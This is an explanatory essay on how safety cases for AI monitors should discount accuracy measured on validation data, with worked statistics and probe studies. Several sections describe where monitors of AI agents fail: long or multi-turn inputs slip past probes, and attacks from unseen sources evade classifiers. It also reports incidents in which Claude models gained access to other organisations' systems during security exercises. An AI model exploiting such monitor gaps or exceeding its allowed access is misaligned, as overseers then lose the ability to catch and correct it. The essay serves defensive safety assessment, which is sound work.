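# How AI safety cases should discount monitor accuracy measured only on data like the validation set

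## What a safety case claims when it relies on a monitor

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft have written them for decades, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to them in their safety policies. Many safety cases for AI systems rely on a monitor, which reviews inputs, outputs or actions and flags the dangerous ones. The monitor may be a classifier, a language model or a probe (a small classifier that reads another model's internal activations). The usual evidence for a monitor is its accuracy on a test set. But real use may differ from the test set, and the people or AI systems being monitored may adapt to the monitor. An assessor then has to decide on a discount, which is how much less credit to give the measured accuracy for these reasons.

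### Claims, arguments and evidence

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators began setting goals instead of prescribing how to build a safe plant, and operators had to argue that they met those goals. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI and divides a case into objectives, scope, arguments and evidence. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's sketch for a model open to anyone with a free account, risk becomes unacceptable when the model has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The scope gives the conditions under which the case holds, including which safeguards are running. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system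 counts as unsafe until the arguments are convincing.

Safety engineers often structure a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result, and an argument as the rule that links the two. The argument is the easiest part to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to an AI template that supports a claim about cyberattacks with evidence but no argument. A safety case that relies on a monitor can easily have the same gap. Its evidence is that the monitor flagged the dangerous cases in a test, and its claim is that the monitor will flag them in use. It also needs an argument for why the test result supports that claim.

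Safety cases also have critics in the industries they come from. Habli and colleagues concede that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work, and that a case can become a paperwork exercise, as a review found after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006.

### Where monitors enter

A developer can argue that its model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, and may then need no monitor. Once the model has those abilities, the safety case has to rest on mitigations, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says of misuse. Such a case uses monitors in two places.

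A safety case can rely on a monitor that watches user traffic. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with two classifiers around an AI assistant. An input classifier checks every request and rejects harmful ones. An output classifier then reads the request and response together and blocks harmful exchanges that the input classifier missed. Both classifiers log what they catch. The developer suspends and then bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, and a person reviews the most serious incidents before the developer reports a user to the authorities.

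The other place is the work of AI agents inside the companies that build them. The monitor is usually another AI model that reads transcripts (records of what an agent did) and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls this monitoring "offline" because the review comes after the agent has acted. The worry is that a misaligned model could use its access to sabotage the company's work, such as its safety research.

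### Miss rate, false alarm rate and threshold

A monitor's miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that it does not flag, and its recall is one minus the miss rate. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) treats misses and false alarms as the two classical errors of hypothesis testing.

Most monitors produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. If a higher score means more suspicion, lowering the threshold catches more dangerous cases but also flags more harmless ones. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), for example, a guard model (a model trained to screen for unsafe content) had an average recall of 33.7% at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, 38.8% at 1% and 44.1% at 2%. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without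 the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

The number of transcripts limits how readily a monitor can flag them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) draws on Anthropic's reporting to put the number of transcripts its monitors flag at roughly 100,000 a week, or one or two in every thousand. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so a false alarm rate of 1% would produce between half a million and a million false flags a week.

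The same volumes make the miss rate hard to measure. False alarms are easy to study because nearly all traffic is harmless, but dangerous cases are scarce and unlabelled. If one transcript in 100,000 contained real sabotage, a team would have to read about 30 million transcripts, and judge every one correctly, to find 300 examples. So developers construct the dangerous cases. Clymer and colleagues have experts write a set of harmful requests, and GovAI reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic test their offline monitors on "synthetic attacks", transcripts built to contain the harmful actions that a misaligned model might take.

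Constructed cases may be easier to catch than real ones. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports results for a detector of prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. One configuration caught 86.2% of original malicious records, 97.0% of transformed ones and 99.9% of synthetic ones. Its overall recall of 94.8% was an average over these groups, so a different mix would have changed it.

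### What 300 flags out of 300 establish

Suppose a safety team tests a monitor that reviews transcripts of a company's internal agents. The team constructs 300 dangerous transcripts, and the monitor flags all of them, so its measured miss rate is zero. Its true miss rate on the validation distribution (the population of cases from which the 300 came) could still be above zero, because the team may have happened to draw only cases that the monitor can catch.

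Call the true miss rate *m*. If the 300 transcripts are independent draws, the probability that the monitor flags every one is (1 − *m*)^300. A monitor that misses 0.5% of such cases would pass the test with probability 22%. At a miss rate of 1% the probability is 4.9%, and at 2% it is 0.2%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a clean result would have a probability of exactly 5%:

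(1 − *m*)^300 = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1.0%.

A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. Taking logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *m*, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so *m* is about 3/300. For any clean test of *n* cases, the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests. Ruling out a rate of 1% at this standard takes 299 clean trials, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

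The 95% confidence level means that if the true miss rate were above 1%, a test like this one would find no misses less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this monitor's miss rate is under 1%, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

### The premises between the test and deployment

A developer who writes "at most 1% missed in deployment" on the strength of this test needs at least four premises.

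1. The 300 transcripts are independent draws. Suppose the team wrote 30 scenarios and had a language model turn each into ten variants. A monitor that catches one variant will probably catch its siblings, so the 300 carry less information than the count suggests. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the count by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of variants per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With *k* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.1 the divisor is 1.9, the 300 transcripts are worth about 158, and the bound rises to roughly 1.9%. (Kaur regards putting the reduced count into the formula as an approximation.) If the variants always stand or fall together, the team has really run 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5%. The choice of unit alone can move the figure a good deal. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for testing AI evaluators, gives an upper limit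 of 13.9% for zero errors over 20 components, and 5.4% when a finer count turns the 20 into 54.

2. The labels are correct. If 30 of the 300 transcripts were in fact harmless, the team has 270 dangerous cases and a bound of 1.1%, which is a small loss. The opposite mistake is more serious. Dangerous behaviour that nobody recognises as dangerous never gets into the test set, and it may well be what the monitor finds hardest. GovAI makes a related complaint about OpenAI's report that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged: this tells an outsider little if employees only notice the obvious cases.

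3. The monitor in use is the monitor that the team tested, with the same model, instructions and threshold. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example updates its classifiers every 24 hours, so the tested version is soon out of date. Staff who are swamped with flags may raise the threshold, and the 300 out of 300 then belongs to a monitor that no longer runs. The team must also have fixed the threshold before the test. If it chose the threshold to catch these 300 transcripts, the clean result was certain in advance and bounds nothing.

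4. The test cases represent the dangerous cases in the deployment distribution, the population that the monitor meets in real use. They can fail to do so in many ways, from unfamiliar tasks to deliberate evasion.

The last of these falls outside the 1% bound, which covers only sampling error, the chance variation in which 300 cases were drawn from the validation distribution. Kaur states formally that a clean result on draws from one distribution places no upper bound on the rate in another, unless a further assumption links the two.

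A monitor's miss rate can be much higher in deployment than on the validation distribution. Suppose the monitor misses every attack of one kind and catches everything else. That kind makes up 0.1% of the cases from which the team draws its tests, but 60% of the dangerous cases in deployment. A sample of 300 would have a 74% chance of containing none of these attacks, so the monitor would probably miss nothing in the test. The 1% bound would be correct for the validation distribution, where the miss rate is 0.1%, but in deployment the monitor would miss 60% of dangerous cases. If the test population contained no attacks of that kind, more testing would not help. With 3,000 transcripts and no misses, the bound would fall to 0.1%, but the deployment miss rate would still be 60%.

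More elaborate statistics do not remove the need for the premise. Schirmer and colleagues choose a monitor's threshold so that its error rate provably stays under a limit, but the proof assumes that the calibration and deployment data come from the same distribution. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* explicitly limits its result to the test's sampling frame and gives no guarantee for unseen classes of component. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues state as separate claims that the test requests are representative of real ones, that the tested safeguards are a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones, and that the model behaves in the evaluation as it does in deployment. Stating these claims doesn't make them true, but it lets a reviewer find them and ask what supports them.

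### From a flag to a stopped action

Even a sound recall figure describes only one link in a chain. For monitoring to stop a dangerous action, the monitor has to see the action, flag it, and have someone respond in time:

P(stopped) = coverage × recall × follow-up.

Coverage is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor checks. Follow-up is the probability that a person reads a correct flag and acts on it before the harm is done. With 95% coverage, 99% recall and 80% follow-up, the product of the three is about 75%, so monitoring fails to stop about one in four dangerous actions, even though the monitor misses only one in a hundred of those it checks. If recall in deployment is only 90%, the product drops to 68%. At the 40% recall from the calculation above, it is 30%.

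The multiplication is valid only if each factor is conditional on the one before it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for evaluating deployed AI systems, builds this requirement into a similar chain from failure to harm. The requirement matters most for coverage. If a company monitors 95% of all transcripts but half of the dangerous actions happen in the other 5%, the formula should use 50% for coverage, which makes the product about 40%.

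Follow-up is probably the least known of the three. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people read about 50 of Anthropic's roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week. That rate, 0.05%, would be the wrong number to enter in the formula, because automated filters and AI summaries choose which flags reach a person. If they work well, a truly dangerous transcript is far more likely to be read than an average flagged one. The size of that difference is not public. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a reviewer.

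A developer could test each link separately and multiply the bounds, but *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three figures gives a result more pessimistic than the 5% level of each. Sending the 300 transcripts through the whole pipeline and counting how many reach a human reviewer is simpler. GovAI recommends that companies publish this share and the share of those transcripts that reviewers escalate. The developer should also measure timing, because an offline monitor reads the transcript after the agent has acted, and a correct flag may come too late to prevent anything. GovAI asks companies to report the lag between an attack and its detection.

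## How deployment data differ from validation data, and how far accuracy falls

Test cases can differ from the dangerous cases in deployment in more than one way. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of distribution shift, and an assessor should too, because they do not all worsen the same error rates.

### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

Let *x* be everything the monitor sees of a case, such as the text of a transcript, and let *y* be whether the case is truly dangerous.

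Under covariate shift the mix of inputs changes, but the right label for any given input does not. In symbols, P(*x*) changes and P(*y* | *x*) stays fixed. A monitor tested on transcripts of one-hour coding tasks might meet week-long research projects in use. Its miss rate and its false alarm rate can both change, in either direction, because each is an average over kinds of case and the weights have changed. For recall the average is

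recall in deployment = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …,

where *w* is the share of dangerous cases in deployment that belong to a given kind, and *r* is the monitor's recall on that kind. The earlier example, with an attack that made up 0.1% of the test population and 60% of dangerous cases in use, was a covariate shift.

Prevalence shift (or label shift) is a change in how common dangerous cases are. P(*y*) changes, but dangerous cases still look like the dangerous cases in the test, and harmless ones like the harmless ones. Suppose half of the test transcripts are dangerous, against one in 100,000 in deployment. Recall does not change, since it depends only on dangerous cases, and the false alarm rate does not change either, since it depends only on harmless ones. What changes is precision, the share of flags that are correct:

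precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

with *π* for the share of cases that are dangerous, *r* for recall and *f* for the false alarm rate. For a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, a million transcripts would give:

| Share that is dangerous | Dangerous, flagged | Dangerous, missed | Harmless, flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
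| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

The monitor catches nine in ten dangerous transcripts in every row, but in the last row a reviewer has to go through about 1,100 flags for each real one. Raising precision to 50% in that row would require a false alarm rate of about one in 110,000. Many false flags can still reduce follow-up, and can lower recall later if reviewers raise the threshold.

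Concept shift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), so that the same input now has a different correct label. Suppose a company lets its agents install software from public registries and later forbids it. Even if the agents' transcripts and the monitor's flags stay the same, some transcripts that the monitor was right to pass now count as misses, so the miss rate rises. If the company relaxes a rule instead, some correct flags become false alarms.

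### A change in the monitored model

Replacing the monitored model with a newer version can cause covariate shift, if the new model writes differently or takes on longer tasks, and prevalence shift, if it misbehaves more or less often. The update can also change the activations that the same text produces, so a probe's old test result may not hold even if the traffic stays identical.

Results for one model can be a poor guide to results for another. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained the same type of probe on several language models and tested each probe on attacks from datasets it had not been trained on. On one dataset of prompt injections aimed at AI agents, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks and the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

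The developer knows when it changes the model and can rerun the test before relying on the monitor again, but traffic can drift without anyone choosing to change it.

### Longer inputs and longer conversations

Google DeepMind has published an unusually direct measurement of how a monitor performs under covariate shift. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They deliberately left some kinds of input out of the validation data and others out of both the training and validation data, partly because training on very long inputs takes a lot of compute. They set each probe's threshold using only the validation data, then tested it on all the kinds of input.

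To make the long attacks, the team placed short harmful requests before, after or among whole code repositories. The multi-turn attacks were conversations that began innocently and turned malicious over several exchanges. The table gives the split and the error rates for three of the probes. The last column is for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as the monitor without any training for the task.

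| Test inputs | In the probes' training data? | In validation data? | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Miss rate** | | | | | | |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | no | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Long attacks | no | no | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| **False alarm rate** | | | | | | |
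| Short ordinary traffic | yes | yes | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Multi-turn harmless security talk | yes | no | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Long ordinary traffic | no | no | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

(The full test also had harmless short questions that resemble attacks, which were in training but not validation, and two sets of deliberately disguised attacks, which were in neither.)

On short attacks, the three probes are within about five points of each other, so a safety case that reported only these results would give little reason to prefer one. On long attacks, one probe misses 3% and the other two miss nearly everything. The linear probe averages its score over the whole input, so a short request in a large body of code has little effect on the result. The selected probe averages over small windows and uses the highest average.

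If a developer deployed the attention probe because of its 10% miss rate, and a fifth of the harmful requests in deployment were long, the probe would miss about 26% of harmful requests (0.8 × 10.0% + 0.2 × 87.9%).

The multi-turn row is harder to interpret because the comparison doesn't separate two possible explanations for the higher miss rates. The probes did much worse on multi-turn conversations than on short attacks, even though they had trained on such conversations, and the selected probe's miss rate tripled. The team set the thresholds without any multi-turn cases, which may have contributed. But Gemini 2.5 Flash has no such threshold and its miss rate rose too, so these conversations are probably just harder to classify.

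The selected probe did better on long attacks than on short ones, so a shift does not always lower accuracy. But this is weak evidence about the next shift, because the team designed the new probes with long inputs in mind and chose this one after comparing architectures on the same test sets. Developers can often reduce the effect of a shift once they have thought of it. Kramár and colleagues, for example, cut the attention probe's miss rate to 1.3% by training it on long inputs, at 22 times the training cost.

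A wider study of guard models found a similar problem at much shorter lengths. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) took short labelled examples from 17 benchmarks, surrounded each with harmless Wikipedia text, and varied the total length from about 250 to about 32,000 words. Across 15 guard model configurations, recall on the unsafe examples fell by an average of 50 percentage points. The falls ranged from 15 points (from 84% to 69%) to 86 points for WildGuard-7B, which caught 86% of unsafe examples at the shortest length and almost none at the longest.

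To test whether length alone caused the drop, Chen and colleagues also filled the whole input with copies of the unsafe text. Recall then fell by 18 points instead of 51. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from dilution, where only a small share of the input is unsafe, and a smaller part from length. Splitting the input into pieces and checking each separately recovered some of the lost recall. These figures should not go into a safety case for an agent monitor, because Wikipedia padding is very different from an agent's transcript, where the surrounding text may give the monitor extra clues or mislead it.

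In both studies, the false alarm rate was a poor indicator of falling recall. The average rate in *LongGuard* rose by only about one point, although a few models did much worse, partly because they gave unreadable verdicts on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues' linear and attention probes raised fewer false alarms on long traffic than on short. Since false alarms are the errors a team can easily count in live use, a team that relies on that count might not notice a sharp drop in recall.

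### Attacks from sources the monitor has not seen

Fomin's study tests a different case, in which malicious prompts come from a source absent from the monitor's training data. The benchmark combined 18 public datasets, with about 105,000 prompts covering jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), prompt injections, plainly harmful requests and ordinary traffic. Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, trained a classifier on the rest and tested it on the one held out. The usual method is to shuffle all the prompts together and hold out a random part.

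The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the probe on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 under the usual test and 0.912 on unseen datasets, so the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

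The averages obscure large differences between datasets. For the six datasets with official test sets, the gap in accuracy between a familiar and an unfamiliar source ranged from 1 to 25 points. The Llama probe's miss rate at its default threshold ranged from 1% to 57% across the six datasets that contain only malicious prompts. Its false alarm rate ranged from 0.4% to 17% across the five that contain only harmless prompts, and was highest on a collection of office emails.

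One likely reason for the gap is that the datasets are easy to tell apart. A classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, and most of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising a prompt's source is usually enough to label it. Fomin does not claim to have shown that this causes the gap. Removing the features that looked most like shortcuts changed almost nothing, a gap of 12.5 points remained among datasets that mix both classes, and seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

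In a later paper, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) recovered a small part of the loss by appending a short instruction to classify the input, then having the probe read the model's activations. Averaged over unseen datasets, AUC rose by up to about four points, depending on the model. A neutral instruction to read the message carefully would appear to have no effect to an assessor who saw only the average, but it helped on two datasets and cut AUC on a third from 83 to 63.

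These results don't predict how far accuracy will fall in a particular deployment. Fomin notes that the measured gap understates the real one when the datasets were built in similar ways, and that it can be too large or too small when the datasets don't resemble live traffic. The test also involves no attacker, so it doesn't measure how far accuracy falls when one adapts to the monitor.

### A retest on real AI incidents

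Researchers constructed all of these dangerous cases. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four real incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic ran its monitors over the transcripts of three of the incidents to see which monitors would have caught them.

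Anthropic's offline monitoring pipeline flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions in the incident that worried the company most. An unanticipated feature of the transcripts lowered the rate. In the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, the same pipeline flagged about half of that model's actions during the attack.

The 1% counts actions, so it is not comparable with a miss rate that counts whole transcripts. Even at that rate, a long incident could produce a flag or two. Anthropic judged that the pipeline would probably not have flagged the Mythos 5 incident and would have flagged the other two. Three incidents are far too few to estimate recall, but they show how much one monitor's performance can vary between cases that seem similar. All three were attacks on real systems during a security exercise.

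The other monitors had different weaknesses. A classifier that screens the actions of Anthropic's coding agent would have blocked 66% of actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55% in the Opus 4.7 incident, but only 7% in the third incident. Classifiers meant to stop users from carrying out cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents. The retest therefore counts against a safety case that relies on the offline pipeline alone, but is more favorable to one that combines several monitors.

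Anthropic says its pre-release tests of the models had not anticipated these incidents. Synthetic attacks for testing monitors probably have the same limit.

### A sepsis alarm in other people's hospitals

Medicine has more experience of outsiders testing a monitor in use. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical software company Epic, scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had already adopted it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, they reported an AUC of 0.63, compared with Epic's figure of 0.76 to 0.83. The alarm missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, even though it went off in 18% of all hospitalisations.

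Part of this fall is a concept shift rather than a failure to generalise to new patients. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had counted cases billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the public health authorities and excluded scores from after the clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides differed on what counts as sepsis and when it begins.

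The choice of definition matters for other sepsis models too. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one model on 198,494 patient encounters under three standard definitions of sepsis, and its measured performance varied substantially. An AI monitor's measured accuracy can vary in the same way when the people who label test cases and the people who review flags define sabotage differently.

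Later studies suggest the 2021 result is one point in a wide range. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in external validations of the first model. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

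Epic released a second version in 2022, and its accuracy has held up. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 encounters at four health systems, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same encounters. But all four systems had tuned the new model on their own past patients before switching it on, which brings the training population much closer to the deployment population. The study doesn't show how the model would have done without that step.

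Even where AUCs were good, thresholds did not carry over between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital system needed a threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale and another needed 37. A hospital that used another's threshold could have caught far more or far fewer than 60% of its cases.

The same data show how prevalence affects precision. At that 60% recall, the false alarm rate was 12% at Oregon Health & Science University and 4% at MetroHealth in Cleveland, but precision was lower at MetroHealth (20% against 26%) because sepsis was less than a third as common there. The unit of counting made a larger difference than the hospital did. Between 13% and 26% of alarms were correct when counted per hospital stay, compared with between 2% and 4% when counted per individual prediction, looking four hours ahead.

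### When accuracy inside and outside rises together

The best case for trusting a test result beyond its own distribution comes from research on image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, using one distribution of images for each task. They tested each model on new images from the same distribution and on images from a different one, then plotted one accuracy against the other on axes rescaled to spread out values near 0% and 100%. On many benchmarks the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. The *R*², which is 1 for a perfect line, was 0.995 for a remake of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Models fell on the same line whether their methods were old or new and whether their training sets were large or small.

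If this result held for monitors, the monitor with the best validation accuracy would also be the best in deployment, and improving validation accuracy would improve deployment accuracy. But the line usually lies below the one along which the two accuracies are equal, so accuracy still falls in deployment, even when the fall follows a regular pattern. To predict the size of the fall, a developer has to know where the line runs for the particular shift between its validation and deployment data.

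*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way to estimate the line relating validation accuracy to deployment accuracy without labelling deployment data. When accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows nearly the same one, and anyone can measure agreement on unlabelled data. This would be very useful for monitors, because developers lack labelled dangerous cases. Unfortunately, on datasets where accuracy doesn't follow a line, agreement doesn't either.

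Miller and colleagues reported such exceptions themselves. One was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue samples that may contain tumours, where the outside test used samples from a hospital the models had not seen. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one.

According to later work, many exceptions are caused by spurious correlations, where a feature goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that under such correlations, the relation between accuracy inside and outside the distribution becomes a moon-shaped curve. Agreement between models follows a separate, higher curve, so a forecast of accuracy based on agreement would be too high. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse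 the relation, so that models with higher accuracy inside the distribution have lower accuracy outside it. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting accuracy under shift. They failed on datasets with strong spurious correlations, but five of them worked reasonably well on a comparison without such correlations.

Monitor data look more like the exceptions to accuracy on the line. Most datasets in Fomin's collection belong wholly to one class, so a dataset's style is an almost perfect but spurious clue to the class. The results fit this reading, although four models are too few to test it. All four probes had AUCs between 0.996 and 0.999 on familiar sources and between 0.83 and 0.92 on unfamiliar ones. Validation scores so close to the maximum could hardly have predicted which probe would do best on unfamiliar sources. Kramár and colleagues' three probes behaved in much the same way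 on long inputs. A safety case could still rely on accuracy on the line, but it would need evidence that the linear relationship between validation and deployment accuracy holds for monitors of the same type, under the kind of shift expected in deployment.

### Can past falls set a default discount?

The published figures don't support a standard number of points that an assessor could subtract from any monitor's test accuracy to account for the drop in deployment.

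There is no obvious way to apply one monitor's fall in accuracy to another. The attention probe's miss rate rose from 10.0% on short attacks to 87.9% on long ones, and the same fall in accuracy could be applied to the 1% bound from the 300 transcripts in at least three ways. Adding the difference in percentage points gives a discounted miss rate of 79%, multiplying by the ratio of the miss rates gives 9%, and using the ratio of odds, a common choice for quantities that cannot exceed 100%, gives 40%. The data give no reason to prefer one of these methods, and the choice matters more than most of the differences between studies.

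The published cases are also a selected group, and the selection can bias estimates in either direction. Researchers tend to study shifts that they expect to cause trouble. *LongGuard* tests long inputs because guard models trained on short text seemed likely to fail on them. A default discount based on such studies would be too large for a monitor whose traffic differs only slightly from its validation data. An assessor who knew only the famous 2021 validation of the sepsis model would have taken 13 to 20 points off any sepsis model's AUC, but the right deduction for the second version, which was tuned locally, would have been about zero.

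Unnoticed misses have the opposite effect, making the fall in accuracy look smaller, because they never become published cases. Anthropic found its fourth incident only after discovering that its first search had overlooked a set of transcripts, and it then scanned about 481 million more. A company that searches less thoroughly will have fewer failures to report. Developers also tend to announce a weakness together with its fix, so people may remember the figure from after the fix. It isn't clear which of these effects is larger, so an assessor can't know whether to correct a default by raising or lowering it.

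Studies that choose their test populations in advance and report results for all of them are less open to this. Fomin's held-out datasets and the four health systems are the closest examples here. Their results vary so widely that the average would be misleading in most individual cases.

A developer can produce the same kind of spread for its own monitor. It can sort its dangerous test cases by task, length, author or type of attack, leave out one group at a time while it trains the monitor and sets the threshold, and report the miss rate on each omitted group. The highest of these miss rates is a more defensible starting point than the average, because the miss rate in deployment is a weighted average over kinds of case and so cannot be higher than the miss rate on the worst kind, whatever the weights.

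This caution requires a larger sample. Suppose the 300 transcripts consist of ten kinds, with 30 of each, and the monitor again flags every one. With only 30 trials and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate for any one kind is 9.5%. An assessor who knows nothing about the mix in deployment can claim no bound lower than that, compared with 1% in the original calculation. A developer that can say how far the mix might shift can claim a bound between the two.

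The 9.5% figure still assumes that every dangerous case in deployment belongs to one of the ten kinds, and that the test cases within each kind are typical. The Mythos 5 transcript would have broken that assumption if its unanticipated feature was missing from all ten. Past falls in accuracy are a reason to discount the measured accuracy for such cases, but they give very little help in deciding by how much.

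## Statistical bounds when the size of the difference can be stated

The clean test on 300 transcripts bounds the miss rate at 1% on the validation distribution. A developer who can also state how far deployment differs from that distribution can often derive a bound for deployment from the 1% with a line or two of algebra, though justifying the stated size of the difference is usually the hard part.

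Both populations contain only dangerous cases, because harmless cases don't affect the miss rate. The bounds therefore also cover concept shift. If a company forbids something it used to allow, the newly forbidden actions become another kind of dangerous case in deployment. The bounds still depend on the other premises behind the 1%, namely independent draws, correct labels and an unchanged monitor.

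### Bounds from a single number

Suppose that a share *u* of the dangerous cases in deployment belong to kinds that the test population did not contain, and that the rest have the same mix as the test. The monitor might miss every case of an untested kind. If *m* is its miss rate on the validation distribution, then

deployment miss rate ≤ (1 − *u*)*m* + *u*.

With *m* at most 1% and *u* = 5%, the bound is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Five percentage points of that come from the untested kinds, so more tests of the kinds already tested can lower the bound by less than one point.

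The 300 transcripts contain no information about *u*. A developer with a random sample of real dangerous cases could check how many fit a tested kind. If about 60 cases all fit, the rule of three would bound *u* at 5%. Each of the two bounds could be wrong 5% of the time, so the 6% would then hold with at least 90% confidence. Few developers have 60 real dangerous cases, and those they have are ones somebody noticed, which probably resemble the tested kinds more than unnoticed cases do.

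A different assumption concerns the density ratio, which is how many times more common a kind of case is in deployment than in the validation data. The deployment miss rate is a sum over kinds, with each kind's share multiplied by the monitor's miss rate on it. If no kind is more than *B* times as common as before, each share is at most *B* times its old value, and so is the sum:

deployment miss rate ≤ *Bm*.

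For *B* = 5 the bound is 5%. More testing helps here, and 1,500 clean transcripts would bring the bound back to 1%. But a single kind that was absent from the test population has an infinite ratio, which makes the bound useless. The kinds also have to be narrow enough that the monitor's miss rate within each kind is the same in both populations.

A bound scaled by the maximum ratio can be much too loose when only one small group has a high ratio. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 for one group and 0.99 everywhere else. Scaling by the maximum has the same effect as making the sample 21 times smaller, which would raise the monitor's bound from 1% to 21%. But those ratios imply that the group has grown only from about 0.05% of cases to about 1%. An assessor can get a tighter bound by counting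 every case in the group as missed and applying the ratio of 0.99 to the rest, which gives 0.99 × 1% + 1%, or about 2%.

Total variation distance requires no list of kinds at all. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. "The monitor misses this case" is an event, so its probability cannot differ between the two populations by more than the distance *d*:

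deployment miss rate ≤ *m* + *d*.

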